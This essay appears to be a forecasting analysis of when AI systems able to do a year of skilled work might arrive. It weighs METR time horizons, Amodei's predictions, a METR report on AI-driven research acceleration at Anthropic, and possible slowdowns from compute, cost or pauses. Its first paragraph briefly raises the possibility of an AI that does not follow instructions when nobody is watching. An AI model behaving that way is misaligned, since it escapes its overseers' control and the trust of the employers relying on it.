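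None of the definitions matches an AI worker exactly. Metaculus requires a robot, but the laboratory director doesn't need one to analyse data. The Forecasting Research Institute requires AI to beat strong professionals in every non-physical occupation, whereas AI workers could be useful to her long before then. Both differences suggest that AI workers could arrive before these median dates. But nearly all the definitions concern what AI can do, and none requires it to follow instructions when nobody is watching.

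### Amodei's reasons

Amodei bases his early dates on two observations. The first is that AI has improved smoothly for a decade, even as public opinion has swung between hype and disappointment. He and his co-founders at Anthropic were among the first to document scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably with more computing power and training. If this improvement continues, he thinks AI can't be more than a few years from being better than people at essentially everything. The second observation is that AI now writes much of the code for the next AI. In January 2026 he thought AI might be one or two years from building its successor by itself.

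The first observation is a grind argument. From it we can predict that models will get better at what companies train and measure, but not how much better they must get to do a job. Amodei told Patel that he sees skills spreading from work that software can check to work that it can't, which would help close the gap between what companies measure and what a job requires, but he was only "almost sure" that they would spread far enough.

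Anthropic's own prediction will soon be tested. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make that prediction precise enough to check, and judges it unlikely to come true. Claude still does most research under human direction, so a system that outperforms Nobel laureates in most fields doesn't seem to be a few months away. If no such system exists by early 2027, Anthropic's date will have been too early, but perhaps not by much. By Todd's rule of thumb, Amodei's January 2026 estimate of "1–2 years" would become one to six years, or early 2027 to early 2032.

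### From a working day to a working year

One can make the trend argument with little more than METR's time horizons. Suppose an AI system counts as an AI worker when it can complete a task that takes a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026. The horizon must double seven times to get from 16 hours to 2,000 (16 × 2^7 = 2,048).

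METR's older estimate of the doubling time was seven months. More recent estimates, including those in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), are nearer four months. A severe slowdown might lengthen the doubling time to two years. The table below also shows how the date changes if the employer wants 80 percent reliability, or if the calculation starts from Naam's estimate of what AI systems manage in OpenAI's own work.

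| Starting point | Doublings needed | 4 months each | 7 months each | 2 years each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, 50% success, March 2026 | 7.0 | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 | 2040 |
| 4 hours, 80% success, March 2026 | 9.0 | Early 2029 | Mid-2031 | 2044 |
| 16 minutes, 80% success, OpenAI's own work, October 2026 | 12.9 | Early 2031 | Spring 2034 | 2052 |

Only one of the nine dates falls after 2046. Even if the horizon started at 16 minutes, it would reach a working year by 2046 as long as it doubled at least every 18 months. The argument for a date within twenty years is therefore much stronger than the argument for any particular year, but it depends on three premises.

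The forecast assumes the trend will continue for seven more doublings, nearly as many as it has already had since GPT-4. That model, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the horizon doubled about eight times in the three years to Claude Mythos Preview. Small changes in the trend's speed add up. If the first doubling took four months and each one after it took 10 percent less time than the one before, the seven would take 21 months, instead of 28 at a constant four months each. If each took 10 percent longer than the one before, they would take 38.

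In the faster case, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would take only 40 months. A real AI system wouldn't acquire an infinite horizon in 2029, but the example shows why forecasters who expect the trend to accelerate get early dates. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls disagreement about acceleration a huge weakness of forecasts based on time horizons.

The date also depends on the starting value of sixteen hours, which is at the edge of what METR could reliably measure in March. At the recent pace of one doubling every four months, an error in that value changes the date little. If the true horizon was half as long, the date would be four months later, and even a tenfold error would shift it by only 13 months. If each doubling took two years, a tenfold error would shift the date by nearly seven years, so the starting value matters much more to somebody who expects slow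 progress.

The most doubtful premise is that a long test task can represent a job. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50 percent horizon is about 20 times as long on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks, but only a half to a third as long on typical tasks inside AI companies. If the horizon on METR's tasks is 16 hours, an easily checked task that takes a working year would be less than three doublings away, and a typical company task of that length would be eight or nine.

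Naam's gap is more than thirtyfold. Allowing for the fact that METR timed non-specialists could shrink it to a factor of three or four, close to Redwood Research's estimate. But an employer would compare an AI worker with her experienced staff, so the whole gap matters to her.

Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon on real work grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts had predicted. We can roughly check this over a slightly longer period, from March to the autumn, using OpenAI's success rates on tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours. If we fit METR's kind of curve to the two success rates for each date, the 50 percent horizon rises from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling every five months. The 80 percent horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes, doubling every 19 months. At that rate, the 80 percent horizon would reach a working year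 in early 2047.

But this calculation is too sensitive to small changes in the results to support such a late date. If the March result for the longer tasks had been 15 percent instead of 13, the 80 percent horizon would have been under six minutes then and would have doubled every four or five months since. The companies will need to publish such results for longer before anyone can tell how fast the 80 percent horizon is growing.

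A horizon of 2,000 hours may also be the wrong target. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead write that they don't know what horizon an automated programmer would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. A year in a job also includes learning from colleagues and adapting when the employer changes her mind, which no test of a single well-defined task covers. The director will probably get an AI worker that can do a year of easily checked programming much earlier than one that can run the laboratory for a year.

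### AI that speeds up AI research

To avoid relying on time horizons, the August update from the AI Futures Project also made a forecast from how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. It extrapolates their extra output, which is the speed-up minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that the speed-up was twofold, that the extra output doubled every five months, and that an automated programmer would correspond to a speed-up of about 20 times. On these estimates, the extra output must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings and gives a date of May 2028.

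If the estimate of the present speed-up is wrong, the date changes less than one might expect. It becomes May 2029 at a speed-up of 1.2 times, the top of the range METR found in an experiment, and September 2027 at the fourfold speed-up Anthropic's staff reported. Kokotajlo was struck that this method, time horizons and company revenue all gave him basically the same answer. But he chose the parameters for all three himself, and he and his colleagues concede in the update that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

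In November, a new measurement moved their forecasts much more. METR staff had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports as the main result that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In September, Anthropic had still reported no sustained twofold acceleration.

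METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of it to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, which matches 80 percent of a doubling on a multiplicative scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Under their most aggressive model, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4 percent. In August, Kokotajlo thought there was a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, he and his colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

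There are several reasons to doubt that one report should move the date so far:

- The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. It falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.
- The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. A slow baseline makes later progress look faster.
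- Much of the public acceleration consists of Anthropic catching up with its competitors, according to Naam. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.
- Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

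Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts by saying that the details could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His motive is reasonable, but the cuts mean that outsiders must largely trust METR's judgement. The case for acceleration also depends on models that outsiders cannot test. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate.

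When a model gives a measured result less than a 4 percent chance, the model may be wrong or the measurement may be too high. Lifland and colleagues mainly adjusted their model. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher became February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a plausible speed-up of 1.2 times in May. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, but several rely on figures from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

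Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, while the company as a whole progressed about twice as fast. METR considers the employees' answers very weak evidence. But even if the employees exaggerated severalfold, one would expect such a difference while people still choose the research directions and wait for training runs. For AI workers to arrive in 2027, AI would have to take over much of the work people still do within about a year.

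In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz says the new estimates point in the right direction but that some people are overreacting. He thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat under 50 percent, and he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He also reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, expects very rapid progress soon and wants a pause until safety and security improve. A difference of a year or two hardly affects the chance of AI minds that people can recruit by 2046, but it matters a great deal to anyone who thinks AI workers must be trustworthy before they are this capable.

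### What could slow it down

A shortage of computing power is the most likely natural cause of a slowdown, especially if chip-making machines become the main limit by 2030, as Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic within 12 months, but it isn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

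A limit that arrives in 2030 might come too late to prevent AI workers. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months until then and every two years afterwards, it would already pass a working year on METR's tasks in 2028. In OpenAI's own work, where the horizon starts much lower, at 16 minutes, it would double nearly ten times before 2030 and reach a working year after three more doublings, in about 2036. The slowdown would have to begin much earlier to move the date beyond 2046.

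Dylan Patel is less worried about electricity, but cost may be harder to avoid. Toby Ord expects noticeable slowing from 2027, and stresses that customers must pay for longer thinking on every task. If AI does an hour's worth of programming for $5 to $48, a 2,000-hour job would cost $10,000 to $96,000, assuming the cost grew only in proportion to length. It would cost more if the model had to keep rereading a growing context. An engineer at $75 an hour would cost $150,000. The AI worker could be too expensive at first, but the price of a given level of ability falls at least fivefold a year, so this would probably delay its use by a few years at most.

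Companies and governments could also decide to slow down. In September, Amodei called for the industry to pace its development. Other leading laboratories supported him, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump did not. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that Amodei has since published a second essay with proposals for legislation. OpenAI has suggested that the industry track the perplexity of its base models, a measure of how badly they predict text, to see how fast AI is advancing. Tracking perplexity could help to enforce an agreed pace, but it would not itself produce an agreement.

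The pauses so far have been much too short to change the long-term forecast. OpenAI's two-week pause in part of its training, described in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), lasted about an eighth of a four-month doubling period. A worldwide pause of two years would move the date from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Such a pause would have to last 18 years to delay AI workers until after 2046, and the countries and companies involved would have to keep to it while the chips they already had became capable of more and more.

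Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, but their dates don't account for either. A reader who accepts their roughly 90 percent chance by 2046, and gives such an agreement a one in ten chance of lasting until then, should lower the figure to about 81 percent.
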